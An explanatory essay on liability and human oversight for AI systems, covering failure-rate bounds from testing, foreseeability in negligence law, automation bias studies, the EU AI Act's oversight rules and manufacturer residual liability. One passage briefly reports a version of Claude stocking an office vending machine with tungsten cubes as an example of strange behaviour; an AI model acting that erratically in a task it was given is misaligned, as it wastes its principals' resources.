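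In adversarial testing, people try to make the system fail. They might submit the same loan application many times, varying only the gaps between jobs, to see when the recommendation changes. This works well for finding faults, but it is a poor way to learn how common they are, because skilled testers look for cases that ordinary customers may seldom produce.

To estimate how often a system fails, a firm needs to test it on a random sample of ordinary cases. Suppose the firm runs 3,000 such tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n tests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, or 0.1 percent for 3,000 tests. Statisticians call this the 95 percent upper bound, because any higher failure rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95 percent of such test runs. The true rate may be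 far lower, even zero, but the tests cannot show that.

| Tests with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound still allows, at a million decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is also an average over everyone in the sample. If 1 percent of the test cases are seasonal workers, the firm has tested only 30 of them, and finding no failures among them is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 9.5 percent in that group. The firm could fix this by testing 3,000 seasonal workers, but only if it has already identified them as a group to test.

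The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble real use, that someone can mark each answer right or wrong, and that the system does not change after testing. Rane therefore wants independent testers to use a representative sample of the tasks the system will do, and wants a new review whenever a company uses the system for something else. She cites a tool that its makers built for bail decisions and later sold for sentencing. Error-free results in bail hearings would not have set an upper limit on its error rate in sentencing.

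A staged release is meant to expose few people to the faults that appear only in real use. Suppose a fault makes one decision in 2,000 wrong and staff need a day to notice it. At a million decisions a day, a full release causes 500 failures. A release to 1 percent of customers causes about five, and the chance of seeing at least one is over 99 percent. A fault that affects one decision in 100,000 will probably not show up in that day's 10,000 trial decisions, although it would cause ten failures a day at full scale. Staging also works only when failures show quickly. A bad loan may take a year to default, and a lender that wrongly refuses a loan never finds out that the applicant would have repaid it.

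Keeping a record of incidents lets people learn from known failures. Selbst expects that cataloguing errors will reveal recognisable patterns in some that at first seem mysterious. He cites a study at Duke University's hospitals in which staff gradually developed a feel for a system that detected sepsis. However, people still suffer the first few incidents, and others can learn from them only if someone recognises them as incidents. The bank that refused the fruit picker, for example, would file the refusal as a routine decision.

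### The exact chain of events or the kind of harm

A maker sued for negligence over harm caused by an automated system is likely to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Whether this defence works depends on whether the court expects the maker to have foreseen the exact chain of events or only the kind of harm. The chain of events behind an AI error is often new even when the kind of harm is familiar, such as a lending model refusing a good borrower or a diagnostic model missing a disease.

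Abungu explains that American courts consider foreseeability at up to three points. A judge first decides whether the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care. A jury then decides whether the defendant was careless, and here the exact injury does not matter. Abungu gives an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two equally drunk friends drive home, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers. Finally, the jury decides whether the carelessness and the injury are closely enough connected, usually by asking whether the injury was of the same general kind as the risk. Courts have sometimes applied this test generously. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court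 held that the death was foreseeable.

Abungu thinks the obstacle for people injured by AI is the judge's decision about whether the defendant owed them a duty of care. Arizona and Wisconsin leave foreseeability out of that decision, but most states include it, and many of those look at the facts of the particular case. A judge who asks whether a developer could have foreseen this precise malfunction may dismiss the case before a jury hears it.

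Selbst argues that the kind of harm an AI tool causes will normally be foreseeable because, as long as the tool has a single purpose, its errors will cause the sort of harm that people already associate with that purpose. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move so odd that one expert took it for a mistake. The move turned out to be excellent, but it was still a move in Go. Single-purpose tools were a fair description of the market in 2020, but Abungu's agents operate websites, write code and direct other agents. Selbst allowed for such a change and noted the odd result that once everyone knows a system could do almost anything, a court might treat almost any harm as foreseeable.

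A claim against the user can be hard to win even if the user knew what kind of harm the system might cause. A doctor may know that diagnostic software makes some errors without being able to tell which diagnoses are wrong. Unless the error is obvious, taking more care with one patient would not help. Selbst concludes that if using the software was reasonable, courts must hold the doctor liable either for every hidden error, which is effectively strict liability, or for none. He expects them to choose none, which would leave injured patients without compensation from the doctor. His argument is persuasive for a doctor who looks at one patient at a time, but less so for the hospital, which could tally the software's results across thousands of patients and may be careless if it doesn't.

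### Makers who could have known

Abungu puts the responsibility further back, with the developer. Engineers decide what a design will take into account and what it will leave out. The specification for a coffee machine covers water, beans and coffee, but not where the beans come from. Similarly, Abungu argues, developers who choose a huge neural network over a simple decision tree gain accuracy but can no longer explain the results, and those who let a system find its own strategy can no longer say what it will do in every situation. Because developers make these choices, they should not be able to use the system's unpredictability as a defence.

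His proposal has three parts:

1. Courts keep the existing law wherever it already lets injured people establish foreseeability without undue difficulty.
2. At the duty stage, judges stop asking about the particular malfunction. They treat any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent as foreseeable to its developer. (Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended.) Where state law lets judges deny a duty on policy grounds, they do so only in extraordinary cases, such as a threat to national security.
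3. Juries still examine the facts when they decide whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was too remote.

Abungu applies this to a hospital whose AI agent schedules operations. The agent wrongly moves a critically ill heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. In a state that examines the particular facts, the developer could argue that the error came from an unforeseeable interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and might win without a trial. Under the proposal, a jury would decide whether the developer had designed and tested the agent with reasonable care. The proposal would not help the fruit picker, because it excludes purely financial losses.

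The argument from design choice is strongest where the developer had a real alternative. If a simple points system would predict loan defaults nearly as well as a neural network, a lender that picks the network accepts opacity for a small gain in accuracy. For an agent that runs a hospital schedule, there may be no transparent design that works, which leaves a choice between an opaque agent and none. Abungu accepts that the risks of such agents are inseparable from their benefits. Building one makes the developer responsible for creating a risk, but does not show that the developer was careless.

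To show carelessness, an injured person needs evidence of what the developer knew or could have found out. Developers have the staff, computing power and access to investigate their systems, while customers tend to assume that a machine that talks sensibly also understands things as a person does. But Rane doubts that developers have enough reason to search thoroughly. A fault that a company found and left unfixed is damaging evidence in court, so a company that expects weak scrutiny may prefer not to find faults.

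Rane would have courts presume that an AI system behaves less predictably than a person and that nobody should use one where its decisions could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing detailed studies of the system's behaviour and passing independent tests whose data and code outsiders can check. This would give companies a reason to study their systems, because they could no longer defend themselves by pointing to how little anyone knew.

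She overstates how little companies disclose. She writes that the developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no testing of how their systems go wrong, but all three publish safety evaluations. One of her own examples of strange behaviour, a version of Claude that stocked an office vending machine with tungsten cubes, comes from a report that its developer, Anthropic, published. Her point about incentives survives this, since a company that chooses what to publish can still leave out the worst results. But disclosure protects only people who can act on it. A bank can read a test report before it buys credit-scoring software. A pedestrian cannot read one before crossing in front of a self-driving car, and Rane agrees that the pedestrian should not have to foresee what the car will do. (Courts may expect more of the person at the wheel, although a Florida jury held Tesla partly liable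 for a fatal crash despite its argument that the driver should have stepped in.)

### Paying for what nobody foresaw

Critics of broader liability say it is unfair to make people pay for harms they could not have anticipated, and pointless because nobody can take precautions against the unknown. Abungu discusses a version of this objection from the legal scholars Esper and Keating, who oppose dropping foreseeability from the question of duty. He replies that his proposal leaves foreseeability for the jury to consider.

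The fairness objection is strong when even the kind of harm was unforeseeable, but much weaker when only the details were. A developer that runs 3,000 tests without a failure and then releases its system for a million decisions a day knows that the tests do not rule out 1,000 failures a day, so it cannot fairly call the first failure unimaginable. That knowledge alone does not make the developer negligent, because the injured person must still identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken.

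Some precautions reduce the harm from faults that nobody can predict. Suppose half of all new releases contain a fault like the one that spoiled one decision in 2,000, and each failure costs somebody outside the company $100. Releasing to 1 percent of customers first cuts the harm from a faulty release from $50,000 to $500, an average saving of $24,750 across all releases. If the delay costs $10,000, the Learned Hand test requires the staged release. A court that required the exact fault to be foreseeable would remove the legal reason to stage it.

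The worry that liability will drive out useful products is better founded, but it depends on the liability rule. Suppose a careful developer earns $200,000 from a product that gives other people another $800,000 in benefits it cannot charge for, and causes $300,000 of harm that no precaution would prevent. Society is $700,000 better off with the product, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $100,000 and withdraw it. Strict liability has this problem, though it avoids most of the argument about foreseeability by making carelessness irrelevant. Under Abungu's proposal, a jury that applied the law correctly would find that the developer had taken reasonable care, so the developer would pay no damages.

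Under Abungu's proposal, a developer would still have to pay its lawyers. More cases would reach a jury, some juries would make mistakes, and a small company might drop a good product because it could not afford to defend it. Abungu says the fear that his proposal would discourage innovation is overstated, because it covers only personal injuries from autonomous agents and leaves careful developers a defence. He does not estimate what the extra trials would cost.

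## Checking whether a person can really prevent the harm

Organisations usually plan to catch the faults that testing misses by having a person supervise the machine. *Human oversight* means that a person can watch, correct or stop an automated system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide it into monitoring and intervening. They point out that people can intervene only if they understand when to act and have enough control to do so.

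To prevent an error, the person must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, have time to act, have the authority to act, and choose something better than what the machine was about to do. If any of these five conditions fails, the harm isn't prevented, so the chance of preventing it is the product of the chances of meeting each condition, given that the earlier ones were met. Here is an example with invented figures for a clerk facing a wrong refusal.

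| Link | What it means for the clerk | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Suspects that the 20 percent estimate is wrong | 50% | 50% |
| Understand | Works out that gaps between seasonal jobs caused it | 60% | 30% |
| Time | Can read the payment history before the next file | 70% | 21% |
| Authority | May approve against the recommendation | 90% | 19% |
| Better action | Approves the loan or finds a specialist, instead of asking for a payslip the applicant cannot have | 80% | 15% |

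The clerk prevents about 15 of every 100 wrong refusals, although no single probability seems very low. Even with 90 percent at every link, the clerk would prevent only 59. The bank gains most by improving the weakest link. Raising the chance of noticing from 50 to 90 percent would increase the total from 15 to 27, while giving the clerk full authority would raise it only to 17. But if the bank's system does not let clerks overturn a recommendation, they prevent no wrong refusals, however alert they are.

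### The ironies of automation

Noticing and understanding tend to get harder as the machine gets better. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, drawing mainly on industrial plants where operators watch an automatic process and take over when it fails. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest, often an odd collection of tasks that require skills people once maintained by doing the whole job.

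An expert who has only monitored a process for a long time loses the fine timing needed to control it by hand. When they take over, they may overcorrect and then be unable to tell whether strange readings come from the original fault or from their own clumsy control. They also don't know the plant's current state well. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds can't prepare this way, and the abnormal situation calls for more skill than usual.

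Monitoring is hard too. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

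Another problem is that a company installs a machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. Paying closer attention would not fix this. Selbst's doctor, who could not tell which of the software's diagnoses were wrong, was in the same position.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She thought a reliable automatic response was essential where a failure develops within seconds, as it can in some nuclear reactors. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, in her view they should not build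 the plant.

Not all of this carries over to a loan office. The clerk sees a new file every few minutes, and an application does not get worse while the clerk thinks about it. There is also less evidence of lost skill than the argument's fame suggests. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that few studies raised the problem and that researchers had not systematically tracked it over time. Attention is a more immediate concern for the bank, especially since Athey and colleagues' model showed that clerks may sensibly choose to make less effort when working with a capable machine.

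### How often people follow a wrong machine

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when their own check would have shown it to be wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a common way to measure it, which is to count the cases in which a person judged correctly at first but then switched to the machine's wrong output.

In an experiment that Wang and colleagues published in 2023, 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans of 200 ligaments, with and without help from AI. Their average accuracy rose from 87.2 percent to 96.4 percent with the AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with its help. Per 1,000 diagnoses, the clinicians made about 128 errors alone and 36 with the AI, of which about 16 came from automation bias, so the AI prevented far more errors than it caused.

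Those 16 errors were still worth preventing, and clinicians at every level of expertise made them. Wang and colleagues identified a range of AI outputs that was especially likely to mislead, and estimated that hiding them would reduce automation bias by 41.7 percent, or about 7 of the 16 errors. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) used a second model to decide which predictions to withhold, and found that this can improve how well people and AI perform together.

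Other experiments have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82 percent to 46 percent. These drops overstate the harm from bad suggestions, because the higher figures include the benefit of good ones. A hospital would also be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong 30 percent of the time.

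*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids the first problem by having the same people read the same brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI raised a false alarm. For very experienced readers, the figure was 19 of 30 in both cases. The study's nine readers are too few to settle whether experience protects people, and Wang's results suggest that it doesn't always.

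Training or selection may also matter outside medicine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an automation bias rate of 9.0 percent among the general public and 3.9 percent among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The experiment tested whether people follow wrong advice, but not whether they miss a problem because the machine fails to mention it, which is the error a clerk makes when bad loans arrive with a low risk score.

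Some of the bias comes from people avoiding extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. A bank creates the same problem if it asks clerks for a written reason when they overturn a recommendation but not when they accept one.

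However, automation bias is not universal. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, finds no evidence that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, giving judges a score had no detectable effect. Judges have more standing than loan clerks and usually more reason to defend their decisions in public, which may explain some of the difference.

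### Whether the combination beats the machine

A reviewer who resists wrong advice can still make the results worse by rejecting good advice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

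| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks that involve choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

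Two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues illustrate the last two rows. In identifying birds, people alone were 81 percent accurate and the AI alone was 73 percent accurate, but together they were 90 percent accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 percent accurate and the AI alone was 73 percent accurate, but together they were only 69 percent accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

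Adding a person tended to make results worse when the machine already performed better than people. That is a problem for anyone who relies on oversight, because those are usually the decisions organisations automate. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports the same pattern in earlier research on matching faces, where people helped by AI never did better than the AI alone.

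The experiments may understate how well people can work with AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Without that information, people cannot learn when to trust the machine. When participants received both the AI's explanations and the right answers, the person and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.30, though the range of plausible values includes zero). When they received only explanations, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). No study had deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain this result.

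The bank could give its clerks this kind of feedback only on approved loans, because it never finds out which refusals were mistakes.

### When an imperfect reviewer is worth having

People who use a system should rarely count every error equally, as studies of accuracy usually do. A missed bleed in the brain, for example, does more harm than an unnecessary second scan. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions and 20 are wrong. A reviewer catches half of the errors but also overturns 2 percent of the 980 correct decisions, so the total rises from 20 errors to about 30. If only accuracy mattered, the organisation should dismiss the reviewer. But if an uncorrected machine error does ten times as much harm as a wrongful reversal, the reviewer reduces the total harm by about 40 percent.

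| | Machine errors left | Wrongful reversals | Total errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| Machine and reviewer | 10 | 19.6 | 29.6 | 119.6 |

The reviewer makes more errors than they remove and still cuts the cost by 40 percent, before pay. In general, let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, *w* the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns, and *k* the cost of a missed error relative to a wrongful reversal. The reviewer reduces the cost of errors when

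*e* × *c* × *k* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

With the figures above, this holds whenever *k* is greater than 1.96.

If the machine improves until it makes only 2 errors in 1,000 decisions, the same reviewer catches one and overturns about 20 correct decisions. The break-even value of *k* rises to about 20. At *k* = 10, the total harm is 20 with the machine alone and about 30 with the reviewer. This assumes the reviewer still catches half the errors. If Bainbridge was right about attention, the reviewer will catch a smaller share as errors become rare, and the case for review weakens further.

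The value of *k* also depends on whose losses count. If only the bank's losses count, $1,000 for a wrong refusal and $6,000 for a bad loan, *k* is one-sixth for refusals. If the fruit picker's lost van and lost season of work also count, *k* may be well above one.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, gives examples that include CV-sorting software and credit scoring that denies people loans. Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, who runs a compliance firm, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

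- understand what the system can and cannot do;
- stay alert to automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or override the output;
- stop the system.

Article 26 adds that the deployer must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. Together the two articles cover most of the chain, but the list of abilities leaves out time, so a clerk could have all five and still have too long a queue to use them.

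Bauer cites draft guidelines from the Commission under which placing a person between a system and the decision does not take the system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn its output. However, regulators can easily check whether a bank appointed and trained an overseer, but they have much more trouble checking whether that overseer would catch a mistake. Bauer treats the knee-scan errors as an example of a failure that Article 14 anticipates but cannot prevent.

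These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I.

If a high-risk system is already on the market or in service by the relevant date, the rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. A bank that installs its scoring software in November 2027 and doesn't change the design could therefore use it for years without complying with Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

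### Does requiring oversight excuse bad systems?

Ben Green, the most prominent critic of such rules, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people generally cannot do what the policies ask of them, so the policies give officials a false sense of security and legitimise systems that would otherwise look too faulty or controversial to use. They also let agencies and their suppliers pass responsibility to front-line staff. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. A democratic body would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

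Green first wants to see evidence that a given agency's reviewers catch errors. Two findings support the reply that people are better overseers than Green supposes, but neither provides this evidence. The judges in *Man and machine* did not defer blindly to risk scores, and Berger and colleagues have some reason to think that feedback would help.

The worked example suggests that even poor review can prevent serious harm, since the reviewer cut the cost of errors from 200 to 120. That is a good reason to keep the reviewer once the machine is in use, but it doesn't justify introducing the machine. If staff working without it had made errors costing 100, the organisation would have done better not to introduce it. Green complains that officials treat the improvement from 200 to 120 as a reason to adopt the machine.

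A more promising response is to divide oversight so that no one person has to catch everything. Gaube and colleagues describe separate layers, in which a reviewer corrects single outputs, developers watch for trends across many cases, and compliance staff enforce legal duties. Staff who watch the bank's totals could find the problem with seasonal workers even if every clerk missed it. Layered oversight comes close to what Green wants, provided somebody also has the power to reject the system.

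*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing much of the oversight of AI agents before they act. Its example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for a research leader. If she approved each reply, she might as well write them herself. Instead she sets rules in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask her, and later inspects what it did and revises the rules. For example, she might require it to pass on every message from a journalist. This makes better use of her time, but her rules can cover only situations she has thought of or discovered during an inspection.

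Green's demand for evidence remains justified despite all of these replies. An organisation that claims a person will catch the machine's errors should measure how many that person catches.

### Signs that oversight is nominal

The easiest figure to obtain is the override rate, the share of the machine's outputs that reviewers change. It means little without the machine's error rate for comparison. If the machine is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases and reviewers change one, they are catching at most 5 percent of its errors. If it is wrong in only one of 1,000, reviewers who change one could have caught every error. A higher override rate is not necessarily better. The reviewer in the worked example changed about 30 decisions in 1,000, and two-thirds of those changes were mistakes.

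Time per case shows whether review was possible. A reviewer who must clear 1,000 files in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. If reading a payment history takes four minutes, the reviewer can read at most 120 a day. Quick decisions on easy cases may be sensible, so the files to examine are those where the machine's confidence was low or the applicant was unusual. If reviewers spend 29 seconds on those too, they are probably approving the machine's decisions without checking them.

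A direct test is to give reviewers cases with known answers. Suppose the bank slips 40 applications with wrong recommendations into the clerks' normal work, and they overturn four. Their catch rate is about 10 percent and, allowing for luck, is unlikely to be above 24 percent. The bank should also include correct recommendations, to find out how often clerks wrongly overturn them. It should keep the planted errors rare, because Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system when someone artificially makes it fail more often.

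The staff can say whether they feel free to disagree with the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers know they may override the system, train on cases where it is wrong, and face no career penalty for overriding it when they have speed targets to meet. If a bank's clerks lose a bonus when they fall behind, and every override takes ten minutes, they have a financial reason to agree with the machine.

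Finally, somebody must be able to stop the system. Useful questions are who that is, how long it would take, and whether anyone has ever done it. A clerk who notices that the software mistreats seasonal workers can help only those whose files reach that clerk's desk. Unless someone can suspend the software's recommendations for seasonal workers while the firm looks for the fault, the bank's other clerks will keep refusing them until somebody fixes it.

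## Choosing who should bear the cost

Even a well-tested system with alert supervisors will cause some harm, and somebody has to bear the cost. The rule about who pays also affects how much harm occurs, because people who expect to pay for harm have a reason to prevent it.

Suppose a car steers itself while its user watches the road. Over a year, staying attentive costs the user $50 in effort, and redesigning the car costs the maker $200 (both figures are invented). Both precautions protect third parties such as pedestrians.

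| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Expected harm to third parties | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| User pays attention | $50 | $600 | $650 |
| Maker redesigns | $200 | $300 | $500 |
| Both | $250 | $200 | $450 |

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make the *cheapest cost avoider* pay, meaning the party who can reduce that total the most. Here that is the maker, because a redesign would bring the total down to $500. Attention costs less than a redesign, but on its own it would leave the total at $650.

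If only one party has to pay for harm, the other may do nothing to prevent it. In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose a rule that gives both a reason to act. Under this rule, called *manufacturer residual liability*, careless users and careless victims bear the loss, and the manufacturer bears it when nobody was careless.

Suppose that buyers will not pay extra for the safety of people outside the car. The main rules then have these results:

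| Rule | User | Maker | Total cost | Harm left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is liable | Inattentive | Keeps the old design | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Careless users are liable | Attentive | Keeps the old design | $650 | $600 |
| The maker is strictly liable | Inattentive | Redesigns | $500 | None |
| Manufacturer residual liability | Attentive | Redesigns | $450 | None |

If only careless users are liable, an inattentive user expects to pay $1,000 in damages and would rather spend $50 on attention. The maker owes nothing, so it keeps the old design. If the maker is strictly liable, it redesigns the car, since $200 for the redesign plus $300 in damages is less than $1,000, but the user has no reason to watch the road. Under residual liability, the user still stays attentive to avoid paying damages. The maker also redesigns the car, because the new design costs it $400, including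 the redesign, while the old one would cost it $600 in damages.

These results would change if users and makers could bargain over safety. If users were strictly liable and could tell how safe each car was, they would pay $200 more for the redesigned car and stay attentive, bringing the total to $450. A strictly liable maker could reach the same total by offering users a $75 discount if a camera showed they were attentive, because their attention would save it $100 in damages. Guerra and colleagues doubt that buyers can judge a machine's safety, since its limitations often appear only in use.

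A court could also find the maker negligent for keeping the old design. Both parties would then take care and the total would again be $450, though victims would bear $200 of it. But the court would have to know that the redesign was possible and worth its cost. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, doubts that courts could decide, for example, whether a car's sensors should detect black ice. A maker that pays for every accident has a reason to act on what its engineers know, even if a court could not have discovered it.

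### How manufacturer residual liability works

Guerra and colleagues build their argument on a model with a user, a potential victim and a maker. The user chooses how much care to take, *x*, and how much to use the machine, *w*. The potential victim chooses care *y* and activity *z*, such as miles walked. The maker spends *r* on research, and an accident causes a loss *L*. The chance of an accident, *p*, falls when either person takes more care. The total cost is

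(*wz*/*r*)*pL* + *wx* + *zy* + *r*.

The first term is the expected harm. It rises when the user drives more or the victim walks more, and it falls when the maker does more research. The terms *wx* and *zy* are the costs of care, which people have to take on every trip. The cost of research is counted only once because better software keeps working however far people drive.

Courts are assumed to require the levels of care *x\** and *y\** that minimize the total cost. The argument then has three steps.

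1. A user who takes at least *x\** owes no damages and bears only *wx*, so there is no reason to take more care than *x\**. A user who takes less bears *wx* plus all the expected harm. That sum is lowest at *x\**, and even there it is more than *wx\** alone, so carelessness never pays.
2. A careless victim of a careful user receives no compensation, so the same reasoning leads victims to choose *y\**.
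3. Since both are careful, the maker pays for all the remaining harm. It minimises *r* + (*wz*/*r*)*pL*, which means spending on research until another dollar prevents only a dollar of harm. In symbols, (*wz*/*r*²)*pL* = 1. For any given amount of driving and walking, that is also the best amount of research for society.

Suppose *wzpL* is 40,000. If the maker spends $100 on research, the expected harm is $400 and the total cost is $500. If it spends $200, the expected harm is $200 and the total is $400. If it spends $400, the expected harm is $100 and the total is $500 again. The maker therefore spends $200, which gives the lowest total.

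If the user and the victim are both careless, different versions of the rule put the loss on the user, the victim or both. The result is the same under every version, because neither party gains by being careless while the other is careful.

Guerra and colleagues add that competition will make optimally safe machines the cheapest, since prices have to cover expected damages. Their formula for the price is doubtful because it sets the price equal to what the last dollar of research saves, which may not cover the cost of the research. The conclusion still holds if competition pushes the price down to the maker's combined cost of research and damages, because the three steps show that this sum is lowest at the best level of research.

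### How carefully and how much

Harm depends on how carefully people do something and on how much of it they do. Economists call these the level of care and the level of activity. Shavell, who developed the distinction in a 1980 article, points out that a negligence rule controls only care, so attentive drivers owe nothing for the accidents they cause, however far they drive.

Suppose the user in the example drives 10,000 miles a year. With both precautions in place, the expected harm of $200 comes to 2 cents a mile. An extra 1,000 miles would be worth $15 to the user, after allowing for the effort of attention, and would cause $20 of expected harm. The user drives the extra miles because someone else bears the $20.

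Manufacturer residual liability has this problem too, since a careful user never pays damages. To solve it, Guerra and colleagues propose that the maker record how much each customer uses the machine and charge for the expected harm. In the model, the fee per unit of use is (*z*/*r*)*pL*. In the example, it is 2 cents a mile, so the extra trip costs the user $20 and is no longer worth making. Adding $200 to the price of the car would not have this effect, because the buyer would pay the same $200 whether they drove 1,000 miles or 20,000.

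Pedestrians have no contract with the maker and pay no fee, so they may still walk in risky places more often than is best overall. Guerra and colleagues accept this because they think makers' research and users' driving usually matter more than pedestrians' walking.

### When users do not pay attention

The case for residual liability is strongest when attention is useful and costs little. Suppose instead that attention costs the user $300, which may be realistic for a car that seldom needs help, given Bainbridge's warning about long, uneventful monitoring. The total cost is then $900 with attention alone, $500 with redesign alone, and $700 with both.

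With the old design, attention is worth its $300 cost because it prevents $400 of harm. With the redesigned car, it prevents only $100, so a court applying the Learned Hand test would stop requiring it. Inattentive users would then not be negligent, the maker would pay for all the harm, and the total cost would be $500. If courts kept requiring attention and users obeyed, society would waste $200 per car.

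Suppose the cost is again the original $50, but 60 percent of users are inattentive regardless of the legal consequences. Under residual liability, the maker pays only for accidents involving the other 40 percent. A redesign would save it $400 in damages on each attentive user's car, or $160 averaged over all the cars it sells. Since a redesign costs $200, the maker keeps the old design, and the average total cost is $860. Under strict maker liability, it would have redesigned the car, and the total would have been $500. With these figures, the maker stops redesigning once more than half of its users are inattentive, so anyone considering residual liability should first measure how attentive users are.

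The rule also gives makers a reason to prove that users were careless. Guerra and colleagues count this as an advantage, because makers will install black boxes and decision logs that help courts find out what happened. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, warns against encouraging developers to design systems that highlight users' negligence instead of reducing harm. For example, a maker could program the car to sound an alarm one second before every crash, so that the log shows a warning even though it came too late to help.

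Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that no legal system has adopted the rule yet, so its effects are theoretical. They also limit it to machines that a person at least partly controls. For a car that no one supervises, the rule becomes one in which the manufacturer is strictly liable but has a defence if the victim was careless.

### Collisions between driverless cars

Shavell argues that even holding manufacturers strictly liable would not make driverless cars safer. In his example, two driverless cars collide and each owner loses $25,000, so the accident costs society $50,000.

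With no liability, Ana bears her own $25,000 loss. If each maker is instead strictly liable for harm to the other car, Ben's maker pays Ana $25,000, which covers her loss. Ana's maker pays Ben $25,000 and recovers the money by charging its customers a fee per mile. Ana's fees average $25,000 for each accident her car is in, so she is no better or worse off than with no liability.

Shavell would have the makers pay the state instead. Ana would then bear her own loss as well as the fee.

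| Rule | Ana's own loss | Ana's fees, per accident | What an accident costs Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Makers pay the other owner | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Makers pay the state | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |

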